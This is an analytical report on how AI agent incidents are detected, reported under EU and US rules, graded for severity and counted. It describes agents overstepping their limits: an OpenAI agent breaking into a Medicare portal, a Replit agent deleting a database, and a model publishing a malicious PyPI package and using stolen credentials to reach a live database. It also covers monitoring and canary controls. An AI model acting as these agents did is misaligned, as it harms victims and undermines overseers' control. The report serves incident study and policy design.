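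Under the US practices, operators should first define each agent's scope and then monitor the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. They should also plant "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. The practices treat monitors as a weak point too, since a monitor that reads a model's output could be compromised by something in that output. The Mitiga co-founder objects that the list leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act. His company sells security services, but the criticism is fair for any guidance that businesses might apply to agents in daily use. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage.

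The best-known figures on detection come from the Agent Incident Ledger, which the security vendor Manifold Security published in October 2026. It lists 59 incidents, of which security controls caught 11 (19%). The median delay to disclosure was 70 days, and most of the technical details were missing.

These figures should not be read as detection rates. A company whose control stops an agent early may never publish anything, so successful controls are probably underrepresented. The 11 is also uncertain, because a public account may not mention the control that detected the incident. And a vendor of security products has an interest in showing that existing controls miss a lot. The 70 days may well be too short, because a ledger from October can't include an August incident that its developer will disclose in December. Slow disclosures are therefore missing from the recent months, and anyone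 comparing periods has to correct for this.

Published delays also measure different things. TechRadar reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. Averaging these delays would make no sense, because the first ends at detection, the second at notice to the victim, and the third at confirmation. If a record gave the date of each step, as the Medicare documents do, readers could compute whichever delay they wanted.

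### Triage and notice to the affected party

After finding an incident, a developer has to decide how serious it is and whom to tell. OpenAI took 29 days to do this in the Medicare case. Kwon said that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests that the company had wanted to know more before writing. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, but the meeting doesn't show that Altman knew of the breach.

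OpenAI then sent its notice to the wrong place, an address where Services Australia collects tips from the public, and wrongly labelled it as only a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later in their daily check, and after a weekend they began confirming that the weakness existed. That is a sensible response to a vulnerability, but OpenAI was also reporting an incident, since its agent had already used the weakness to read internal files. A message labelled as a break-in by an AI agent would presumably have reached senior staff sooner.

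Services Australia rated the event as low impact. This was probably right about the damage to Medicare, but it was a less useful guide to who should be told. An AI agent that breaks into a government website on its own initiative is important news for people who work on AI safety, even if it takes nothing of value. The AI Safety Institute heard about the event on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved it. A triage form could avoid this problem by having separate questions about the harm and about what the event reveals.

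Early notices can also be wrong, and a database entry made on the first day of this case would have contained errors. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but on 29 September it listed credentials among what the model had accessed. Between those dates, a briefing for the minister said there was no evidence of access to credentials "or data", although the email had already mentioned internal program files. Marles said on 24 September that the agent's contacts with three other government bodies appeared "entirely normal", but OpenAI's later apology covered activity at all four.

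*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Medicare corrections partly support this warning, but they don't justify waiting 29 days to tell a victim that an intruder has been in its system. The victim can take a website offline before the analysis is complete.

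Victims may also have reasons to delay disclosure. On 18 September, after reports that OpenAI was about to publish more incidents, the agency's head of security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. Some coordination is reasonable while a weakness can still be exploited, but the portal had been offline for three days by then, and the released messages show that officials were worried about publicity as well as security.

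### Who must report what, to whom and by when

As of December 2026, few agent incidents trigger a specific legal duty to report. The main rules differ in whom they cover and when the reporting deadline starts to run.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
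| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | As under Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Applies to signatories |
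| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US agencies' key practices | Operators that train or evaluate agents | NIST and NSA | None that binds | Voluntary |

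The incident-reporting rules in Article 73 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and those in certain regulated products. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the duties for sensitive uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028, so the Article 73 deadlines have little practical effect for now. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category even after those dates.

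Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, does. Its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is the most relevant to agents, because these breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. After the first report, a signatory updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting in stages is a good answer to the Frontier Model Forum's concern about rushed reporting.

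**California and New York.** Both states use the narrow definition of a "critical safety incident", which in most cases requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has good reason to believe so.

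Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. The Chinese rule mainly concerns illegal content rather than security incidents such as an agent breaking into a server.

The Medicare breach shows how much these rules leave uncovered. Nobody was hurt, so it would not be a critical safety incident in California unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. A duty to report it under the EU's rules is doubtful because the model was internal and the victim was in Australia. Where the rules in the table do require a report, it goes to an authority. None of them obliges the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, although data-protection and cybersecurity laws may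 require this in some cases.

Shorter deadlines would also have removed only part of the delay. Suppose that OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 15 days of discovery, and that it discovered the breach on 12 August. Notice would have come by 27 August, 69 days after the breach instead of 83. A 72-hour deadline would have reduced that to 57 days. No deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened the 54 days between the breach and its discovery. Legislators who want faster reports therefore need to require monitoring as well, because a company that monitors less will find fewer incidents to report.

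California exempts incident reports made to authorities from its public-records law, and its Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. These rules protect trade secrets and security details, but researchers will not be able to match the summaries with individual cases in the public databases.

### The voluntary US channel

The US agencies have added a way to report control incidents even when no one is hurt. An operator should first meet its legal duties, including any cybersecurity reports it must make to CISA. It should then send information about control incidents and near misses to two centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. Finally, it should share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA.

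Reports through the US channel should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which system it compromised. This improves on a standard cybersecurity report. The Medicare email described a weakness in a server, and an engineer could use it to fix the server but would learn little about the agent. A report that also explained what the agent was trying to do and which limits it had ignored would let other developers check whether their own agents behave the same way.

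Operators should notify the parties whose systems an agent exploited and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' security staff. The Mitiga co-founder says that the document overlooks victims, and it does give them little advice on what to do themselves. But it goes further than any of the laws above on notifying victims.

The practices are voluntary, which is a weakness. A summary by practising lawyers in National Law Review notes that they don't address legal privilege, and advises companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve it. This is sound advice for a company that expects to be sued, but it may also mean that the internal analysis of what went wrong, the most informative document about an incident, is never shared outside the company. Other industries offer confidentiality and immunity because these protections can make companies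 more willing to share.

### What the report templates ask for

A standard template can prevent some of the loss if it includes the right fields. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They cover the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic context and some features of the AI system. A template by Dixon and Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly covers the type of event, the harm and its severity, technical data, the circumstances, those affected and the response.

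The European Commission's draft template for Article 73, published in September 2025, focuses on the system, the event, its likely cause and the corrective action. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice asks for the chain of events, the harm, the available evidence, the response and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues, commenting on an earlier draft of the Code, complained that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

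| Information | OECD | CSET | European Commission and Code | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and those affected | Central | Central | Central | Starting point |
| Description of the AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access for investigators |
| Cause | Limited | Through technical data and circumstances | Yes, as the reporter's analysis | Central, with three groups of causes to test |
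| Prompts, chain of thought and actions | Not a focus | Not a focus | As evidence, where available | Essential |
| The agent's tools | Not a focus | Not a focus | Where they contributed | Essential |

The main difference is that a reporter using the official templates describes an event, while Ezell and colleagues want the records that would let someone else check the description. If OpenAI had filled in a harm-based form on 10 September, it could honestly have reported no known access to credentials, and only someone with the agent's activity log could have found the error.

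Including full logs in every report would be unreasonable, and publishing them would be dangerous. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a report should contain from what developers and deployers should retain and give investigators on request. A short report would be enough for most events, and the retained evidence would be available for serious or puzzling ones. The same division would suit counting incidents, because a tracker needs a few reliable fields for every event but not the chain of thought.

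A useful form for agent incidents would extend the OECD's list with the agent's task and permissions, the first out-of-bounds action, how the operator found it, whether a control intervened, and the dates of detection and notice. These details are easy to record at the time but very hard to recover later. The Ledger's figure for controls would be far easier to interpret if every report had included how the incident was discovered.

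### What independent investigation adds

Even a complete incident report comes from a company with something at stake. An outside investigator can check the facts, ask questions the company did not ask and disagree with its conclusions. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, METR disputed OpenAI's account of what the agents were after. The agents' goal matters for prevention, because hiding the test's answers better might do little to stop agents that are trying to learn how the scoring program works.

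METR needed material held by OpenAI to count 70,000 messages between agents. A developer decides by agreement what such an investigator may see and publish. For METR's report on GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, for example, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning traces and background information about it. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR disclosed this and said it had accepted no such approval for any other report on its website at that time.

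That was a model evaluation, but the same problem is worse in an accident inquiry because the company has more to lose. Giving an investigator access without the right to publish can still improve safety inside the company, but it does much less for outsiders who want to know whether the count is right. To judge such an agreement, a reader needs to know at least whether the investigator chose which runs to examine, whether it could see the raw logs, and who had final approval of the text.

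Aviation has a stronger arrangement. Wei and Heim describe the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has no power to regulate and is insulated from politics. Companies take part in its inquiries because they get access to information about the accident. The closest equivalent in the Medicare case was the forensic investigation that Australia set up with help from its Signals Directorate. Investigators could examine the government's own servers freely, but they had to ask OpenAI for information about the agent.

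The US practices suggest a more modest check that companies can carry out themselves. People should verify the key facts of an incident, and models from outside the original model's family should cross-check them. No company can review billions of runs by hand, so models have to help, and this check guards against the risk that a reviewing model shares the blind spots of others in its family.

### Choices in the design of a reporting system

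Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and pesticides, and classify them by seven choices:

1. whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable
2. who submits and receives reports
3. whether the system covers safety, security or rights incidents
4. how far the danger has developed, from a hazard to actual harm
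5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
6. whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
7. what the recipient does with the reports, such as sharing, auditing or punishing

The analysis covers safety and rights incidents caused by general-purpose AI and excludes attacks in which outsiders compromise an AI system. It therefore applies more directly to control incidents than to prompt injection.

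A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. If a regulator can fine a company for what it reports, a voluntary system run by that regulator will receive few candid reports. Wei and Heim found that few systems aim for both accountability and learning, and they suggest separate systems instead. American aviation has both kinds. The regulator runs some, but NASA runs the voluntary system for near misses and other safety concerns. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can protect the identity of reporters.

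The United States is starting to divide AI incident reporting in a similar way. State laws require reports of the most serious incidents, and two federal centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA, collect voluntary reports of the rest. Neither agency is a regulator, which should help NIST win trust, but companies with foreign customers may hesitate to send transcripts to the NSA because it is an intelligence agency.

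Wei and Heim also stress coverage, meaning how many of the people who know about incidents have a way to report them. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories all report pesticide incidents to the authorities, because no single group sees all the harm. Knowledge of agent incidents is similarly spread among developers, the businesses that deploy agents, their users and outside victims. A system that accepts reports only from developers would have recorded the Hugging Face incident as an unexplained attack until OpenAI came forward. Independent databases take reports from anyone, but Wei and Heim note that these databases lack backing from industry and government and often lack the details needed to learn from an event. Eight of the nine industries do not rely on such databases alone.

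Wider coverage brings more duplicate and poor-quality reports, so it needs staff to merge and check them. It also needs two-way reporting channels. The US practices advise developers to set up inbound channels, through which a victim could tell a developer that one of its agents was misbehaving.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. Head Topics describes mandatory reporting within a set time, a new regulator that can impose penalties, and some protection for companies that report promptly. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises The Guardian, says only that the government will consider a reporting duty. No such duty is in force, and the government has not yet set the deadline. On Wei and Heim's analysis, a regulator with heavy penalties will find it hard to collect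 reports of near misses as well, so Australia may need a second channel for those.

Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out a proper way to notify the government. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the only notice had gone to a public inbox. A named contact on duty around the clock and a form that distinguishes a break-in from a weakness could have saved several days in September without any new penalty.

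## Grading the severity of an incident

After recording an incident, people need to grade its severity. The grade affects who hears about the incident and how quickly, and it is the severity term in the formula for expected loss. But people use "severity" to mean several things. For example, Services Australia's "low impact" rating of the Medicare breach described the damage, not what the agent had been willing to do.

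### What goes into a grade

Most grades start from the kind and size of harm, such as money lost or people injured, and the number of people or organisations affected. Spread and duration matter too. An agent that damages one company's files for an hour does less harm than one whose errors reach the company's customers for a month.

Reversibility can change an incident's grade considerably. Lemkin got his data back after the Replit deletion, whereas Step Finance recovered less than a fifth of the $27 million in tokens it lost. Leaks are often harder to reverse than deletions, because a backup can restore a deleted file but nobody can be sure that every copy of a leaked file has been destroyed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) assesses reversibility in four steps: whether anyone can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems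 and restore the state of society.

The sensitivity of what the agent reached is separate from the amount. OpenAI's agent read internal files at Medicare, and the incident would have been far worse if those files had been patient records. Gomez and colleagues also want grades to reflect how vulnerable the affected people are, for example whether they are children.

The most disputed input to a severity grade is harm that could have happened but didn't. The Copilot flaw would get a very low grade for actual harm and a high one for potential harm.

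### Harm scales with anchored levels

A harm scale has a few ordered levels, each with a description, or anchor, of the harm that belongs there. Much of the current work builds on *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. It separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. It also separates harm that occurred from harm that reasonably could have. Hoffmann and Frase left severity levels to future work.

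Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to grade the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database across ten categories of harm derived from CSET's. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13 categories with five levels each, after adding psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.

A closely related ten-category scale comes from a 2026 Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's reasoning in between. MIT FutureTech, a research group, publishes the full scale. Four of its categories are the most relevant to agents:

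| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Brief, local disruption at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Moderate to significant local disruption | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Widespread regional disruption, or failure of a critical service | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
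| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Regional to national collapse | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Continental to global collapse | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

If an event causes several kinds of harm, the grader uses the highest level. Step Finance's loss is therefore Substantial. The Replit deletion and the Medicare breach would probably be Negligible, unless the clean-up cost more than $10,000.

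The scale makes few distinctions at the severities where agent incidents are most common. It covers everything from minor injuries to human extinction, so two of its five levels are for national or global disasters. No category covers unauthorised access itself, so a break-in is graded only by its consequences. The financial column also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

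Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, have an even coarser scheme for loss of control over AI. It combines severity with persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The scheme may help a government plan for disasters, but it would again give the Replit and Medicare incidents the same grade.

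### Why a vulnerability score is not a severity grade

Security teams already have a familiar number from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and it is tempting to use it for incidents. In version 3.1, the base score for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component is:

**impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]**

**exploitability = 8.22 × V × L × P × U**

**score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place**

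C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability that an attacker could cause. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. If all three are 0, the score is 0. The other four values are larger when the flaw is easier to exploit. V is largest for attacks over a network, L for simple attacks, P for attacks that need no privileges and U for attacks that need no action by a user.

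Suppose anyone on the internet could easily read all of a server's data without logging in, but couldn't change or delete anything. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Their sum is 7.48 before rounding the two terms, which rounds up to 7.5, a "high" score.

This calculation does not include whether anyone has used the flaw, how many victims there were or what they lost, so the server scores 7.5 both before and after a break-in. CVSS has optional metrics for the availability of attack code and the system's importance to its owner, and version 4.0 replaced the formula with a lookup method, but the score still describes a weakness rather than an incident.

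Many agent incidents also involve no software flaw to score. The Replit agent, for example, deleted the database using valid credentials. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has developed AIVSS, an extension that adds features of agents, such as autonomy and access to tools, to a CVSS score. This helps in deciding which weakness to fix first, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent that deleted one test file from an agent that deleted a hospital's records through the same weakness.

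### Rules with several thresholds

Another approach is to ask whether an incident exceeds any of several limits. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major incidents in their computer systems. Gomez and colleagues list these thresholds from its detailed rules:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
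- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU member states
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

An incident is major if it affects critical services and either exceeds at least two thresholds or involves successful malicious access that could lead to data loss. Firms must also add together related incidents with the same root cause.

A bank can check most of these limits against its own records, which makes them more practical than verbal anchors. They also make it unnecessary to decide how many affected clients are equivalent to a given loss in euros. But the result is only yes or no. A firm that loses €110,000 and one that loses €1 billion have both exceeded the financial threshold, so the rule is a poor way to estimate mean severity, though it works well for deciding who must report.

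### The stress test of escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues designed a similar set of rules for AI incidents and tried it on ten cases. Their question was whether an incident needs an international response. The eight criteria form a flowchart:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does existing regulation exclude it, as it often does for military uses?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or the developer's loss of control?
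4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the grader assesses them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a failure which could affect other systems or countries?

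An event that meets the third criterion goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed. So does an event with level 4 harm that has spread across borders. Lesser warning signs lead to an alert. All other events get a "discard" grade, which means only that no international response is needed.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored espionage using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; pro-Kremlin material planted in AI training data |
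| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, but harm that accumulated was harder to grade. At its peak, Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one such image might reach level 2 or 3, so grading the images one at a time would never escalate the case. It escalated only because the fourth criterion allowed them to assess the images together. They found no equivalent provision in California's SB 53, and found that the EU AI Act acknowledges the problem but does not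 develop the point.

The table makes the results look clearer than they are. Gomez and colleagues write that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the level 4 test once grouped, but they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical anchors. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine these, so escalating them took some judgement beyond the written levels. The team also wrote the criteria, chose the cases and did the grading, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Ten selected cases are enough to reveal a design fault but not to estimate how often it occurs.

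The problem surely applies to agents too, although only three of the ten involved agents and neither of the main examples of accumulated harm did. If one faulty instruction caused a billing agent to overcharge 50,000 customers by $40 each, every overcharge would be Negligible on the MIT scale, but the total of $2 million would be Substantial. A record could correctly list 50,000 incidents at level 1 or one incident at level 3, depending on its rule for merging events. If it also listed losses in dollars, the total would be $2 million either way.

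Gomez and colleagues conclude that some harms have no separate events to grade, and they propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate of these harms instead.

### One package on several scales

In 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercise connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 outside systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's live database.

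The table shows this incident's severity grade under different schemes. The last two rows are Anthropic's judgements, and the others are interpretations of the published criteria.

| Scheme | What it measures | Grade for the PyPI incident |
|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech's five levels | Realised harm | Negligible or Minor |
| DORA, if the security company were a bank | Disruption and intrusion | Major only if a critical service was affected |
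| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Need for an international response | Alert, or Escalate if this was a loss of developer control |
| Stix and colleagues' degrees | Severity and persistence | Deviation |
| CVSS | A software weakness | No score for the incident |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Impact | Below another of its three incidents |
| Anthropic, later assessment | The model's conduct | Most concerning of its four incidents |

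On the MIT scale, the grade depends mostly on what was in the database. Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people would make the incident Minor, and data on more people would raise it to Substantial. Without such data, it is Negligible unless the affected companies spent at least $10,000 on investigation and repairs. The cost of their staff time could easily reach that amount, so a low grade partly reflects missing information.

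Under DORA, the intrusion into the database matters more than how briefly the package was available. A lawyer could still argue about whether access by a model trying to solve an exercise is "malicious". The leak of credentials from the company's scanner might deserve a CVSS score, but the CVSS formula doesn't account for the model's decision to publish malware.

In the stress test, Gomez and colleagues graded the coding agent's attack on a maintainer as an alert, not a loss of developer control. The PyPI incident in the third row had more serious effects, and Anthropic found out about it only later. But the model was still working on its assigned exercise, and the session ended when it timed out, so an alert seems the better grade here too.

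Anthropic's two rankings are the most instructive because they cover largely the same events but put different cases first. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies the most serious impact as that of Claude Opus 4.7, which took credentials from a real company and reached several hundred rows of production data. In its later assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths to publish a package despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

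The PyPI incident looked less harmful but more worrying in the second account than in the first. The July account described 15 real systems, one of them a security company's scanner. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. It also withdrew its earlier suggestion that the events were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's alignment. Separate, dated grades for consequences and conduct would show both changes, whereas lowering, raising or keeping a single severity grade would not show what had changed.

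Grading a model's conduct requires access to the transcripts and the model, which usually only the developer has, and a developer may be lenient with its own product. The grade can also depend on what the model "believed", and Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about this based on the model's own statements. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Until it does, Anthropic's ranking, which is not flattering, is the best available evidence on the models' conduct.

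A grade can also depend on the source used. The AI Incident Database entry for the PyPI case includes reports that cover all three incidents disclosed in July, so anyone who grades the whole entry by its highest severity level may end up grading the Opus 4.7 case rather than the PyPI case.

### Grading harm that did not occur

Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that fails to see a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps away, it is a near miss, and if the street is empty, it is an issue that could lead to harm in future. The car makes the same mistake in all three cases. If only realised harm is graded, the mistake gets the lowest severity grade whenever the street happens to be empty, so the grade is a poor guide to whether the car should be on the road.

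Security researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues graded the realised harm at level 2 or 3 but the potential harm at level 4 or 5.

Potential harm is hard to grade because it has no natural limit. If the PyPI package had stayed online for a week, the result might have been much the same, because its name came from a fictional company's instructions and ordinary programmers had little reason to install it. If the model had instead put malicious code into a popular package, the damage could have been enormous. A grader who imagines the first alternative will rate the incident's potential severity near the bottom of the scale, while one who imagines the second could rate it at level 4.

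A workable rule would be to change one circumstance at a time and record which one. For the PyPI package, the grader could ask what would have happened if ordinary company computers, rather than scanners, had installed it. Others could then dispute a particular assumption, though the grade would still involve guesswork.

Actual and potential harm should have separate grades, just as a count of incidents should separate demonstrations from real losses. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) classifies actual harm as an incident, serious incident or disaster, and potential harm as a hazard or serious hazard.

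### Adding up harms of different kinds

Giving an incident a single overall grade requires comparing different kinds of harm. On the MIT FutureTech scale, one death is Substantial and a loss of $150 million is Severe. Taken literally, the rule of grading an incident by its highest level of harm ranks the financial loss as worse than one death, or even 99 deaths, which few people would defend.

Mylius, one of the scale's designers, says he does not claim that levels in different categories are equivalent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the report of the Delphi study, gives an example. Permanent authoritarian rule shares a level with "more than 1 million" deaths, but it might belong with more than 100 million. Even so, MIT offers a chart of incidents by their highest rating in any category, which makes sense only if the levels are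 roughly comparable.

Using the highest level also gives an incident at level 3 in five categories the same grade as an incident at level 3 in one, which is what went wrong with the deepfakes. Adding the levels together would count some harms twice, because categories overlap. A destroyed server, for example, is both property damage and a financial loss. A scale with 13 categories would also produce higher totals than one with 10.

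MIT's more modest solution is a separate view of incidents rated high in several categories. Readers can see that an incident did several kinds of harm without having to accept a formula for weighing one kind against another. An insurer that needs a single figure can convert the harms to money, but it should publish how it does so, because most of the disagreement will be about the conversion.

### Averaging levels as if they were quantities

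The levels of a harm scale are ordinal, meaning they rank events by severity but don't show how much worse one event is than another. People often average the levels anyway, and the results can be badly misleading.

An average of severity levels gives far too little weight to the largest losses, because each step from level 2 to level 4 multiplies the financial range by 100. For example, an agent that causes two losses of $10 million, both at level 3, has an average severity of 3. So does an agent that causes one loss of $100,000, at level 2, and one of $1 billion, at level 4. The first agent's losses total $20 million, while the second's total just over $1 billion, about 50 times as much.

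Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to divide 100 points among the five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over five years. They then calculated each risk's mean severity out of 5. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" both had a mean of 3.49, but the experts gave the former a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the latter 16.6%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference may not be real, but risks with the same mean severity can differ in their chance of catastrophic harm.

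For a record of incidents, the number at each severity level is much safer to use than an average level, and nearly as short. An average level of 2.4 also can't be used in the formula for expected loss. Averages are still a quick way to sort a long list, and Saeri and colleagues publish the probabilities alongside them.

### Whether raters agree

A severity grade is of little use if it depends on who assigns it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded each of ten incidents in ten categories of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. The study measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two grades, so a gap of three levels counts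 nine times as much as a gap of one.

The reviewers had the same instructions and read the same reports, but their ratings agreed with a kappa of only 0.31, which by convention is "fair". This may somewhat understate their agreement, since kappa can be low when most ratings fall at one level, as can happen when a typical incident causes only a few of the ten kinds of harm. The figure is also based on only two reviewers and ten incidents.

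The pilot then compared eight language models' labels with those the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. On severity, several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' 0.31 agreement with each other. This supports MIT's claim that its automated grading agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but the reviewers agreed little on severity. The comparison is also uneven, because the models were compared with a consensus, while each reviewer was compared with another individual's first attempt. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, averaged over all five of the study's classification tasks.

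Ratings differ more for some harms than others. Mylius's earlier spot checks suggested that his tool's rating differed from a person's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, more often in categories whose levels are defined in words than in those defined by numbers. Hoffmann and Frase found that CSET's annotators disagreed more about intangible harm. In one of their cases, a camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call this harm to the fans or the referee, and others only a disappointment.

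MIT chose its ten incidents to cover a broad range of AI risks, so the pilot doesn't give a separate figure for agreement on agent incidents. Graders could agree more on these, because money lost and records exposed can be counted, or less, because public accounts so often omit those numbers. A small study could test this by having several people independently grade the same 50 agent incidents for realised harm, potential harm and conduct, and publishing every rating. Until then, a difference of one level between two agent incidents may be due as much to differences between graders as to the incidents themselves.

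## Turning incident counts into rates

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. That count would be alarming if agents had carried out 1,000 tasks, but reassuring if they had carried out a billion. Turning it into a rate means dividing it by a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks, and the choice of measure can change the rate far more than a few missed incidents would.

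### Choosing a measure of exposure

There are at least six candidates, and each suits a different question.

| Measure | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (an agent working from start to finish once) | Tests, where the developer logs every run | A run can last a minute or a day |
| Tasks | Deciding whether to give an agent more work | Tasks differ in size, and one task may take several runs |
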